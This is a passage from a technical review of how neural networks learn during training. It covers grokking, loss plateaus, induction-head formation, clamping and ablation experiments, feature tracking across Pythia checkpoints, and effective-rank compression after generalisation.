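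The delay can also help researchers separate properties that usually appear together. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare neural collapse and flatness, which are both often associated with generalisation. In neural collapse, the hidden states for each class gather tightly around their own average, and the averages spread out evenly. Flatness means that small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, and the paper's measure of it corrects for the size of the weights. In transformers trained on arithmetic tables, the clustering began during memorisation, but flatness appeared only around the time the networks began to generalise.

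Han and colleagues then prevented networks from clustering. These networks generalised just as well, which is good evidence that generalisation does not require neural collapse. When the researchers pushed networks away from flat solutions, generalisation came late, even in image classifiers and language models that do not normally grok. The case that generalisation requires flatness is less complete, because these networks still generalised, only later, and the researchers call flatness only "potentially necessary".

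### The dispute over relevance

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that grokking is not a practical concern in training the largest models. It appears mainly on small algorithmic datasets and becomes less extreme as the dataset grows. The known ways of producing it on images or text mostly rely on making the initial weights much larger than usual. Miller and colleagues could also induce it by adding input dimensions of irrelevant information. The curves look less striking when they show loss instead of accuracy. If grokking rarely happens in practice, an explanation that fits only grokking may have no value beyond solving a puzzle.

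Researchers disagree about how common grokking is. Han and colleagues cite reports of it in deeper networks and on real-world data. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since some researchers count any late improvement as grokking, while others expect near-perfect training accuracy followed by a long wait and then an abrupt rise in test accuracy.

The experiments are still useful despite this objection. Jeffares and van der Schaar themselves value grokking both as a testing ground for broader theories and for the methods that have come out of it, including progress measures and a numerically more stable version of the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. The modular-addition study shows that a generalising circuit can grow while both the training and test curves are flat, but not how often this happens in larger models, where many circuits contribute to each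 answer. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to analyse one circuit, and their two measures apply only to modular addition.

### A held-out test

The classic grokking experiment trains a network on part of a table and tests it on the rest. This held-out test is the easiest of the tests described earlier, and a network can score perfectly on it while failing completely on the others.

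The network has learned a rule that covers the whole table, but it can apply that rule only to symbols whose positions on the circle it has already learned. If one of the 113 numbers never appeared in training, the examples would provide no gradient for its embedding, as with the always-zero input in the linear network, so nothing would move it to the correct angle. At the learning rate and weight decay setting that Nanda and colleagues used, weight decay would shrink the embedding by 0.1% per step, to less than a ten-thousandth of its initial size after 10,000 steps. The circuit also could not switch to another modulus without retraining, because every frequency in it is a multiple of 2π/113.

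## Experiments that lengthen, shorten or remove a plateau

Nanda and colleagues showed that their finished network needs its modular-addition circuit, but they did not show that the circuit's slow formation caused the plateau. Barez and colleagues likewise point out that ablating (switching off) an induction head in the final network shows only that the behaviour depends on that head at that checkpoint. To find out what causes a plateau, researchers have to intervene during training. They make one part of the network easier or harder to learn and see whether the jump comes earlier or later.

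### Why ablating every checkpoint is not enough

A researcher could also test a component at every saved checkpoint, but even that can mislead. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, explain why with a toy network that learns the product of three factors a, b and c. It extends the two-weight network described earlier. In the simplest version, each factor is a single number that starts at 0.1 and should reach 1. Gradient descent gives

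da/dt = bc(1 − abc),

and matching equations for b and c. The product reaches 0.5 after 9.1 units of time. If c is 1 from the start and stays there, this takes 2.3 units, and if b and c are both 1, it takes 0.6 and there is no plateau. So a is quick to learn by itself. In the full network it is slow because its gradient contains the factor bc, which is only 0.01 at the start.

Suppose a researcher instead saves checkpoints from an ordinary run and inserts the correct *b* and *c* into each one. Halfway through the plateau, *a* has only grown from 0.1 to about 0.18, because it grew alongside the small *b* and *c*. The repaired checkpoints therefore also show a plateau and a jump, and *a* appears to form abruptly. In the other method, which Singh and colleagues call clamping, the correct values stay in place throughout training.

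### A plateau in a sliding-sum task

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) looked for the cause of a plateau in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. The input is a list of 16 numbers from 1 to 16. The first output copies the first number, and each later output is the sum, modulo 17, of the input number in that position and the one before it. For example, a list that begins 5, 14, 9, 3 gives 5, 2, 6, 12, because 5 + 14 = 19, which is 2 modulo 17. Training and test loss both stayed flat before dropping suddenly. Each step used 256 new examples, so the two losses were practically the same and this was not grokking.

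The network soon got the first output right, which only takes copying. A network that does this and guesses the rest gets about 12% of the outputs right. Its other outputs were repetitive. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of outputs equalled the next one, compared with about 6% in the correct answers. The hidden states at different output positions became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means they point the same way), so the network was computing almost the same thing at every position after the first.

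Other tasks also had partial solutions. When adding numbers of up to four digits, the network first learned the leading digit of the answer, which is always 0 or 1. When rearranging a list, it first learned to output the right symbols in the wrong order.

The network's repetitive outputs didn't come from repetition in the training data. In a task with running totals, neighbouring numbers in the correct answer are never equal, yet the network still used only a few different numbers during the plateau. Gopalani and Hu think repetitive outputs are easy to learn. When the task was to repeat the first number 16 times, the loss had no noticeable plateau.

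To get a sum right, the head has to attend to the two numbers being added. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of all attention that fell on the correct positions, using absolute values because their simplified attention allows negative weights. The share rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over the run, with a notable increase between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling.

### Changing the attention during training

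Gopalani and Hu tested whether slow learning of attention caused the plateau by multiplying the attention on the correct positions by a constant, for every output except the first. If the correct positions hold 5% of the attention, multiplying by 10 raises their share to about 34%, and multiplying by 0.2 lowers it to about 1%. In separate runs, they froze parts of the network at their values from the end of a normal run and trained the rest from random weights.

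| Change | Plateau | Similarity of hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | Long | Peaks at about 0.95 |
| Correct attention × 10 from the start | Shorter | Peaks briefly at about 0.6 |
| Correct attention × 0.2 or × 0.5 from the start | Longer | Stays high for longer |
| Finished embeddings, plus the weights that decide where the head attends | None | Reaches about 0.45 |
| The same, plus the head's other weights | None, and slightly faster learning | Reaches about 0.15 |
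| Finished perceptron | Remains | Hidden states still become nearly parallel |
| Finished embeddings and output layer | Remains | Hidden states still become nearly parallel |

The plateau disappeared only in runs that started with trained attention weights. These runs also started with trained embeddings, but trained embeddings did not help on their own, so the attention weights must have made the difference.

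The failure of the finished perceptron is weaker evidence, because a perceptron trained with one set of embeddings depends on information being in particular directions, and new random embeddings put it in others. Singh and colleagues ran into this problem when they froze a network's first layer at its finished weights. The second layer learned much faster if those weights came from a run with the same seed. A finished part can therefore be useless in a new network even if it was hard to learn in the old one.

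Multiplying the correct attention entries also scales their gradients, so a factor of 10 gives the network better attention and makes it learn that attention faster. The result still supports attention as the cause of the plateau, but it doesn't separate these two effects. Gopalani and Hu also leave open why attention is slow to learn. The plateau appeared even though their version of attention omits the usual normalisation, which others have blamed for plateaus. It was longer with ordinary attention.

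They looked for the same symptoms in language models. Four Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, generated eight tokens in response to each of 100 school science questions. The average similarity of the hidden states in the last layer was between 0.4 and 0.65 at the start of training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers were one token repeated, such as a line break. In the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, another open model, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600.

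This check did not change the attention, so it does not show that attention held these models back. The symptoms also have a simpler explanation. A language model that has learned only how common each token is will make much the same prediction everywhere, so its final hidden states will be similar.

### How two heads make an induction circuit

The best-known jump in language models also depends on attention. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied it in 34 transformers. Suppose a text mentions "Marta Ruiz" and later "Marta" again, and each name is one token. Two heads in different layers work together to predict "Ruiz":

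1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position. The position of "Ruiz" now also records that "Marta" came before it.
2. At the second "Marta", the induction head looks for a position whose record matches the current token, and finds "Ruiz".
3. The induction head copies "Ruiz" forward, which makes it a more likely prediction.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, and Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by testing heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. Singh and colleagues presume that neither head does much to lower the loss without the other. This is the same kind of dependence as in the product abc, where no factor can grow quickly while the others are small.

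Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. This gap was below 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By about 5 billion it had reached roughly 0.4, where it stayed, and it was similar in models of very different sizes. A gap of 0.4 means that the model gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for the large models was only the first 1–2% of training. The overall loss curve also had a bump, where the loss briefly fell more steeply than just before or after. One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

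Induction heads would explain how the models' predictions changed. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at predicting names that had already occurred, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

Still, these observations show only that several changes happened together, and Olsson and colleagues had just 15 checkpoints for the large models. They also suggest that the changes may have a common cause. The model may be learning to combine its layers for the first time at this point, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible.

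### The smeared key

Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. An attention head computes a query for the current position and a key for every position it can draw on, and it attends more to positions whose keys match the query. In the modified models, the key for position j also includes part of the key for the position before it:

new kⱼ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁.

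Each head learns its own α, and σ(α) is always between 0 and 1. At 1 the head works as usual, and at lower values the "smeared key" lets it match the preceding token without a previous-token head.

With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they otherwise never do to any great extent. In models with two or more layers, the transition came earlier. The one-layer result is stronger evidence, because a model with a single attention layer cannot combine heads across layers, so the common cause that Olsson and colleagues worried about cannot explain it. But the experiment doesn't isolate induction perfectly, because a smeared key also lets a head do other things, such as match a pair of neighbouring tokens. Olsson and colleagues rate the experiment as medium evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones, which have more ways of combining heads.

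Olsson and colleagues switched off the induction heads in small models without perceptrons, which removed almost all in-context learning from the start of the transition to the end of training. They did no such ablations on their largest models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the test in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights, on artificial token sequences. Without induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance, and the 3-billion-weight model did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. These results show what finished models rely on. The smeared key is better evidence of what started the jump, although it is less clear-cut.

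In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time until an induction head appears in a minimal task grows with the square of the context length. They derived this for a modified transformer, so it may not carry over to language models.

### Many heads, but still one jump

Singh and colleagues used a smaller task to find out which part of the circuit causes the delay. Each prompt showed two images of handwritten characters, each with a random label, followed by another image of one of the two characters. The network had to give that character's label. It had two layers with eight attention heads each and no perceptrons.

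During the plateau its accuracy was about 50%. There were five possible labels, so it had learned to choose between the two in the prompt but not to look up the right one. Then accuracy jumped to 99.99%. The network also did well on characters and pairs of labels that were absent from training. An unseen number would have defeated the modular-addition network, but here a separate image network, already trained, supplied usable inputs even for new characters. (With much longer training, some networks lose this kind of in-context learning again.)

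All eight heads in the second layer came to behave like induction heads to some degree. Switching off the strongest head lowered the score by about one percentage point, and switching off any other single head hardly changed it. These small effects understate what each head can do, because the heads' contributions add up and each can make up for the loss of another. The strongest head alone scored 98%, and so did the other seven without it.

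Barez and colleagues cite this experiment as a case in which many heads change gradually and their combined effect is a sharp transition, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the network still jumped when Singh and colleagues trained it with only one second-layer head. The jump came later, whichever of the eight heads they used. Extra heads therefore make the jump happen earlier, as the theory of linear attention also predicts, but they aren't necessary for it.

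To find its source, the researchers clamped different parts of the circuit in a network with a single second-layer head:

| Part held at perfect performance throughout training | What the loss did |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| Everything the first layer contributes | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 75,000 iterations |
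| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | Closer to a smooth fall |
| Where the induction head attends | Smooth fall, no plateau |

They conclude that the jump comes mainly from three parts that have to develop together: passing information from one token to the next, matching the current token against it, and copying the label. The network learns each part fairly smoothly when the other two are already in place. Earlier explanations mostly left out copying, which researchers assumed was easy.

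The three parts also explain why different changes to the data delay the jump. Adding more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding more labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes appear on the loss curve as a longer plateau. One weakness is that clamping the first layer also made the task slightly easier, because it separated information that normally overlaps in the hidden state.

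### Grammar, facts and simpler solutions

Work on grammar provides some evidence of the same kind. Barez and colleagues describe a study by Chen and colleagues (2024) of masked language models, which fill in missing words using the text on both sides. During a sharp drop in the loss, some heads began to attend to grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. Scores on a grammar test rose only afterwards. Suppressing this attention during training delayed the grammatical ability, which suggests that the heads contributed to it. Singh and colleagues note that such experiments mostly work by adding a penalty to the loss, which is less direct than clamping. A penalty can also slow learning in general, so the evidence would be stronger if an equally strong penalty on unrelated attention did not cause the same delay.

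Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found that language models also went through a long plateau before learning facts about individual entities. The length of the plateau depended on how often the different entities appeared in the data. The attention circuits that recall the facts formed during the plateau, and performance then improved rapidly. This order fits the idea that the network has to learn where to attend before it can store and retrieve the facts, but the order alone can't prove it, for the same reason that the timing of induction heads couldn't.

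A partial solution may also hold a network back. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* studied transformers trained on random sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. The networks first gave every symbol the same probability, then predicted the symbols most common in the prompt, and then switched quickly to counting which symbol followed which. The study found evidence that the simpler solutions delayed the correct one. In the staircase targets described earlier, learning a simple term instead helps the network find the next, because it makes the next term easier to detect. A partial solution can hinder learning if it lowers the loss without pointing towards the next step.

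### A shared bottleneck

In most of these cases, attention has to find the right positions before the rest of the network can use what is there. Until then, the later layers receive much the same mixture at every position, so they can do little better than give the same answer everywhere, and they provide little gradient to improve the attention. This mutual dependence also slows down the product abc, and it would produce a saddle point too. Gopalani and Hu's network and Singh and colleagues' network both lost their plateaus when they had the right attention from the start.

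The evidence for this is uneven, though. Researchers removed the plateau for the sliding sum and the labelled characters, but only moved it in Olsson and colleagues' larger models. In the grammar experiment, they made the ability appear later.

The part of attention that causes the bottleneck also varies. Giving Singh and colleagues' network a perfect previous-token pattern barely changed the jump, and when there were many labels, the delay came from copying, which happens after the head has found the right position. For the sliding sum, one head in one layer is enough, and it attends to the same positions whatever the numbers are.

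That last difference also matters for generalisation. An induction head finds its target by content, so it can work on unseen combinations of tokens or characters. The sliding-sum network finds its targets by position and learns a separate representation for each one, so a seventeenth number would require position representations that training had never adjusted.

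## Saved checkpoints of language models

Experiments that remove a plateau need many new training runs. These are practical for a network with one or two layers but rarely for a language model, so researchers who study language models mostly work with existing checkpoints. They can test each checkpoint, examine its internals and switch parts of it off, but they cannot change the training run that produced it.

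### What the released series contain

Pythia has models from 70 million to 12 billion weights, each with 154 checkpoints. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists the alternatives. OLMo, with 1 or 7 billion weights, has about 1,450 checkpoints, and OLMo 2, with 7 or 13 billion, has about 960. BLOOM is much larger, with 176 billion weights, but has only 21 intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can follow its training only coarsely. They can't follow the training of Llama 3, Gemma 2 or Qwen 3, which include some of the strongest of these models, because the developers released no intermediate checkpoints.

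The Pythia suite includes checkpoints from step 0, every power of two up to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2 million tokens. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which would be about steps 1,200 to 2,400 in Pythia. Pythia has only one checkpoint in that range, at step 2,000, so the checkpoints can't show how abrupt the change was.

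Pythia's age is another limit. The series dates from 2023, and its smaller models never learn many of the tasks researchers want to study, so their checkpoints contain no transition on those tasks. The checkpoints also stop at the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text.

### A million learning curves

Researchers who want more closely spaced checkpoints have to train their own models. For *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five models, each with 124 million weights and a different seed. Each model went through the 5.1 billion tokens of training text about six and a half times. The researchers saved 222 checkpoints per run, 100 steps apart at first and 25,000 apart at the end, and measured the loss on the same million held-out tokens at each checkpoint.

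After 100 training steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000 they mostly wrote coherent sentences. Their predictions came closest to the frequencies of single tokens around step 1,000, then to the statistics of token pairs, and later to those of sequences of three, four and five tokens. A token's frequency alone explained 76% of the variation in when the models learned it, which fits the quantisation model's assumption that networks learn the most used skills first.

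In Chang and colleagues' training runs, the average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on individual tokens often dropped or rose suddenly. Much of this variation was not noise. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of the other tokens. That figure reflects the whole curve, including its final level, so it does not prove that every sudden change recurs. But the curves they plotted have similar peaks and dips across runs.

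Each run used the text in a different order, so a sudden change that recurs at about the same step cannot come from one particular batch. Chang and colleagues conclude that the model first has to reach a certain state, and they argue that some abilities depend on earlier ones. The evidence for the first claim is good, but the second needs more evidence because the two-layer linear network described earlier also learns a weak pattern late, suddenly and at a predictable time, even though that pattern doesn't depend on any other.

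Some predictions got much worse before they recovered. Chang and colleagues found 269 tokens that showed strong forgetting but had a very low final loss. For 92% of these, the loss at some point rose suddenly by more than 2.5 bits, which means the model's probability for the right token fell to less than a fifth of what it had been. A model can improve its predictions overall and still give less probability to the token that happened to come next, so a rise like this isn't always a setback.

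Predictions for rare phrases can also keep changing after the average loss has levelled off, so finding out whether a model's outputs have settled requires checking rare phrases separately.

### Splitting the loss by direction

Predicting a single token may take several skills, so its loss can also hide jumps. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss both by token and by direction in the space of weights. Their method, POLCA, works as follows:

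1. At regular intervals during training, find the direction in which the loss has the greatest curvature, excluding directions already found, and add it to a list.
2. For each token and each pair of successive checkpoints, estimate how much movement along each direction changed the loss.
3. Add up these changes over time, which gives every token a separate curve for each direction.
4. Drop the directions along which the average loss did not fall, because they mostly reflect weights swinging back and forth. For each remaining direction, drop the tokens whose own curve rises.
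5. Group the remaining tokens by the shape of their curves, and look for what the tokens in a group have in common.

The estimate in step 2, for token x and direction b, is

(b · ∇L(x, wₜ)) × (b · (wₜ₊₁ − wₜ)),

plus a small correction for curvature. The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along b, and the second is how far the weights moved along b. Suppose the slope is −2 along one direction and +3 along another, and the weights move by 0.05 and 0.03. The two contributions are −0.10 and +0.09. The token's loss falls by only 0.01, although two much larger changes took place.

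Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA, which splits the loss along chosen directions, on a transformer with 9 million weights that added three-digit numbers. When they grouped output tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the groups matched the position of the digit but not whether it involved a carry. At most 51% of the tokens in any group involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best group found with POLCA. Random directions still produced a group with 90%, so most of the improvement came from splitting the loss, and less from choosing the directions carefully.

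They also trained a model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia. One group consisted of predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, two groups of similar noun phrases moved in opposite ways. One group contained phrases that renamed the noun before them, and the other included items in lists.

In the arithmetic model, the average loss levelled off at about step 1,000. Kangaslahti and colleagues counted a group as having a hidden breakthrough if its curves accelerated most, on average, after that step. By this definition, 35.5% of the POLCA groups had one, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. The share fell to 3.1% with random directions. But every curve has a point of greatest acceleration, however gentle, so the count measures how late the acceleration came more than how sudden it was.

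The ordinary loss on the same tokens often stayed smooth, so a breakthrough along one direction is not itself a jump in performance. Other directions may cancel it out. The result on carrying is better supported because the researchers knew in advance which digits involved a carry.

POLCA would be hard to apply to the released series because it needs closely spaced checkpoints. Pythia has one every 1,000 steps, compared with every 200 for the Wikipedia model. Kangaslahti and colleagues expect wider spacing to leave less signal for the grouping.

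### Features across checkpoints

Other researchers follow changes inside the model. They look for features, which are directions in the hidden state that each represent a property of the text, such as "this is a plural noun". To find features, they train a sparse dictionary, a long list of directions from which they can approximate any hidden state by adding a few together. But the entries in a dictionary trained on one checkpoint have no matching entries at the next, so researchers can't use that dictionary alone to tell what became of a feature.

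Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, solve this with a crosscoder, a dictionary that several checkpoints share. It approximates the hidden state at checkpoint t as

hₜ(x) ≈ cₜ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,ₜ,

where cₜ is a constant. The activation fᵢ(x), which measures how strongly feature i is present in the text x, is the same for all checkpoints, and only the direction dᵢ,ₜ varies. A penalty during the crosscoder's training shrinks dᵢ,ₜ almost to zero at checkpoints where the feature is not in use. Its length therefore tracks how far the feature has developed.

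Ge and colleagues applied crosscoders to a middle layer of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights, using 32 of the 154 checkpoints. The table below shows the order of events, and its last two rows come from the larger model.

| Steps | Tokens (approximate) | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Some features already existed in the random network; they weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded |
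| Before 1,000 | Up to 2 billion | The loss fell quickly as the model learned the frequencies of tokens and token pairs |
| Around 1,000 | 2 billion | Most later features began to form, and most directions turned almost at right angles |
| 1,000–5,000 | 2–10 billion | Features that respond to the previous token appeared |
| 10,000–100,000 | 20–200 billion | Most induction features and features that depend on wider context appeared |

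The turning point at step 1,000 is approximate, since the neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000. The induction features appeared much later than Olsson and colleagues' induction heads, so related structure probably keeps developing long after the heads first form. Some features appeared abruptly and others gradually. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100, and the complexity ratings came from another language model.

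Most features lasted for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Only 21 of those checkpoints come from step 1,000 onwards, so a feature that formed in that period had to be present at nearly all 21 to pass 60%.

A crosscoder gives each feature the same activations at every checkpoint, so a feature that changed its meaning would look like one feature fading and another forming. Xu and colleagues instead trained a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, starting each from the one before, so an entry could keep its place and take on a new meaning. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, features for single tokens existed from the start, while those for broader concepts, such as user authentication, formed later and mostly gradually.

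Xu and colleagues measured this by taking the 25 inputs that activated a feature most strongly at the final checkpoint and tracking, across checkpoints, how similar their hidden states were to each other, compared with those of random inputs. This works for features still present at the final checkpoint, but it would miss one that formed early and then disappeared.

### Stable meaning, drifting direction

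Xu and colleagues found the drift of feature directions mentioned earlier, and it ended only late in training. A feature can keep its meaning while its direction drifts because the rest of the network can adjust. If every hidden state in a layer rotates by 10 degrees and the layers that read it rotate to match, each feature has a new direction but no output changes. A detector built on a feature's direction at one checkpoint may therefore fail at a later one, even if the model still represents the same thing.

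Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, report a similar split in Pythia models with 160 and 410 million weights. They trained an independent dictionary at each of seven checkpoints and matched features by the inputs that activated them. About 50 features in each model persisted through most of training. At step 1,000, their activation patterns already resembled the final ones, but their directions bore almost no resemblance to the final directions. The researchers selected these features for their stable activation patterns, which partly explains the early resemblance in those patterns.

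Stecher and colleagues also put the directions from step 1,000 back into the finished models. In the smaller model this raised the loss by 0.96, slightly more than removing the features (0.90). They conclude that most of these features' importance comes from later adjustment of their directions. But the loss would also rise if the directions had only rotated during training, because the finished layers would no longer read the features from their old directions. Singh and colleagues had the same difficulty when they moved a finished layer into a network with a different seed.

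*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that features can also change after accuracy has levelled off. It compared Pythia checkpoints after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Detectors for particular word fragments gave way to features for whole groups of words, such as nouns derived from verbs. One feature, for the fragment "man", had 52% of its measured effect at the first checkpoint, 1% at the second and 46% at the third, so a feature can lose its influence and regain it. Three checkpoints are too few to show how often that happened in between.

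### Circuits whose parts change

A model can continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" by detecting the repeated name, suppressing it and copying the other one. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* tracked the circuit for this task through training. Attention heads joined and left the circuit, but the algorithm stayed the same. Once the main functions had formed, the set of components usually became more stable, especially in larger models, though it sometimes shifted substantially even late in training.

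Whether the algorithm stayed the same depends on how finely you describe it. The network can keep suppressing the repeated name while changing how it detects the repetition. So the finding is evidence that these steps stayed the same, but not that every computation within them did.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, describe the reverse case, in which a component stays but what it does changes. In a prompt such as "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", an induction head has no earlier "big" to look up. Function-vector heads instead compute a compact representation of the task, which in this case is giving the opposite. Across 12 language models, learning from a few examples in the prompt depended mainly on these heads, especially in the larger models. Many of them had been induction heads earlier in training.

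This complicates the usual account of induction heads, but less than it may seem, because the two studies measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text, whereas Yin and Steinhardt measured success on tasks with worked examples, and the two can depend on different heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. Alternatively, the same heads might be well placed for both functions. A test would have to prevent these heads from becoming induction heads and see whether they still become function-vector heads.

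### Do the lower layers settle first?

Older work on image networks suggested a tidier order, in which the layers closest to the input settle first. *SVCCA* (2017) compared each layer during training with its final state in two image classifiers. The method looks for pairs of directions, one from each version of the layer, whose activity across many inputs is as strongly correlated as possible. It then averages the correlations:

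ρ̄ = (1/m) Σᵢ ρᵢ,

where m is the size of the smaller layer.

If the final version of a layer is just a rotated copy of the earlier one, the score is 1. By this measure, a layer can settle while its feature directions are still drifting, so the older finding does not conflict with Xu and colleagues'. The order is also partly expected, since each layer takes its input from the layers below and can hardly settle while that input is changing.

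Language models fit this pattern only loosely. Ge and colleagues found that most features in the first two layers of the smaller Pythia model existed from the start. But early layers mostly deal with single tokens, and even a random network gives each token its own hidden state at the input, so such features can exist before the model has learned anything.

### What had settled in each study

The studies disagree less once each result is tied to what it measured.

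| Study | More stable | Still changing |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Outputs: average loss late in training | Outputs: predictions for rare phrases |
| Ge and colleagues | Mechanism: which features exist, once formed | Mechanism: their directions, slowly |
| Xu and colleagues | Mechanism: what a formed feature responds to | Mechanism: its direction, until late in training |
| *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* | Mechanism: the steps of the algorithm | Mechanism: the heads that carry them out |
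| Yin and Steinhardt | None identified | Mechanism: what individual heads do |
| *SVCCA* | Mechanism: lower layers, ignoring rotation | Mechanism: higher layers |

None of these results shows that the weights themselves stop moving. POLCA is not in the table because it identifies when the loss changes but does not test whether anything has settled.

### From timing to cause

Ge and colleagues also tested whether the model used the features they had watched appear. For sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", they ranked features by their influence on the choice between singular and plural verbs. Removing a few dozen of the top features disrupted the model's performance across checkpoints, and keeping only a few dozen restored it. The model therefore relied on these features at the checkpoints tested, but such tests can't establish what held the ability back, as the product abc showed.

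Barez and colleagues note that several kinds of attention head specialise within the same stretch of training. A jump in that stretch coincides with all of them, so its timing can't show which kind, if any, caused it.

Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Frankle and colleagues (2020) in which forked training runs differed only in their random batches. Runs that forked early could end in different low-loss regions, with higher loss on the straight line between them, but when runs forked later, the loss usually stayed low along that line. After some point, the random batches therefore no longer determined which region the network would reach, even though its weights were still changing.

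The same design could test whether a structure causes an ability. A researcher would start from a checkpoint just before the structure forms, prevent it from forming in one copy, train another copy normally, and compare when the ability appears in each. As in the grammar experiment, a third copy should have an equally strong restriction on an unrelated part of the model.

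## Training continued long after the jump

Many experiments on small networks stop soon after the network has learned its task, so they can't show whether the structure present at the jump lasts. In some longer runs, the network's internals become much simpler while its answers stay correct, and in others the network loses the ability it had gained.

### Effective rank at the jump and at the end

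Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, a single-author audit of grokking measurements, followed the embeddings of small networks long after they had generalised. The main measure was effective rank, which estimates how many directions a weight matrix really uses. If singular value decomposition splits the matrix into patterns with strengths σᵢ, and pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σⱼσⱼ² is each pattern's share of the total squared strength, then

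effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern has 70% of the total and three others have 10% each, the effective rank is about 2.6.

Truong trained two-layer perceptrons on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps. To make the networks grok at different speeds, Truong held the norm of all the weights at a fixed multiple of the norm that an unrestricted network reaches when it groks. Other runs used ordinary weight decay without this restriction, and some of them trained networks on parity, a task outside modular arithmetic.

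| Perceptron | Effective rank at the jump | Effective rank at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, norm held at 1.00 times the reference | 46 | 42 |
| Addition, norm held at 1.05 times the reference | 48 | 12 |
| Addition, ordinary weight decay (median) | 37 | 18 |
| Multiplication, ordinary weight decay (median) | 35 | 18 |
| Parity, ordinary weight decay | 23 | 3 |

Someone who measured only at the jump would conclude that the first two networks had equally complex embeddings. But the network in the first row never quite reached perfect test accuracy, so its high final rank coincided with incomplete learning. Truong does not claim that any published study reached a false conclusion by measuring at the jump.

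The fall in rank fits the clean-up that Nanda and colleagues saw in their modular-addition network. Their five-frequency circuit needs only ten directions, so the rank should fall to around ten or less once training has removed nearly everything else. But effective rank only counts directions, so it does not show whether the frequencies in use at the jump are the ones that remain.

### Dating when a measure has settled

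Truong's procedure for dating the compression works as follows:

1. Record test accuracy and the measure throughout training. The jump is the first step at which the median test accuracy across seeds reaches 90%.
2. Average the measure over the last tenth of training to get its floor, and check that the floor is itself stable.
3. Set aside any setting in which the network did not fully generalise or the measure hardly fell after the jump.
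4. Find the first step at which the measure has completed 90% of its fall from the jump to the floor. If the rank falls from 48 to 12, this is when it reaches 15.6.
5. If a run ended before that point, report that it was too short.
6. Do not claim that one setting settles earlier than another if too few settings remain or the rank correlation between them is undefined.

The procedure includes a check on the floor because of what happened in perceptrons with weak weight decay. They grokked at a rank of about 22 and stayed there for a while. Long afterwards, their weight norm roughly doubled and the rank fell to about 4. A researcher who had stopped on the first plateau would have recorded 22 as the final value. No finite run can rule out another such change, and Truong does not present the procedure as a general proof of convergence.

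With the norm held fixed, compression came a median of 18,000 steps after the jump for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as the networks took to reach the jump. The lag is about 11,000 steps if compression is counted from 80% of the fall and about 25,000 if it is counted from 95%, so the safer claim is a lag of at least 10,000 steps. Raising the accuracy threshold for the jump to 99% still leaves a lag of about 20,000 steps, so the delay is not just the last part of the rise in accuracy.

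The sixth step was also useful. Across five addition settings, a higher weight norm seemed to delay compression, with a rank correlation of 0.95. When Truong extended the range to nine settings, the correlation dropped to 0.29.

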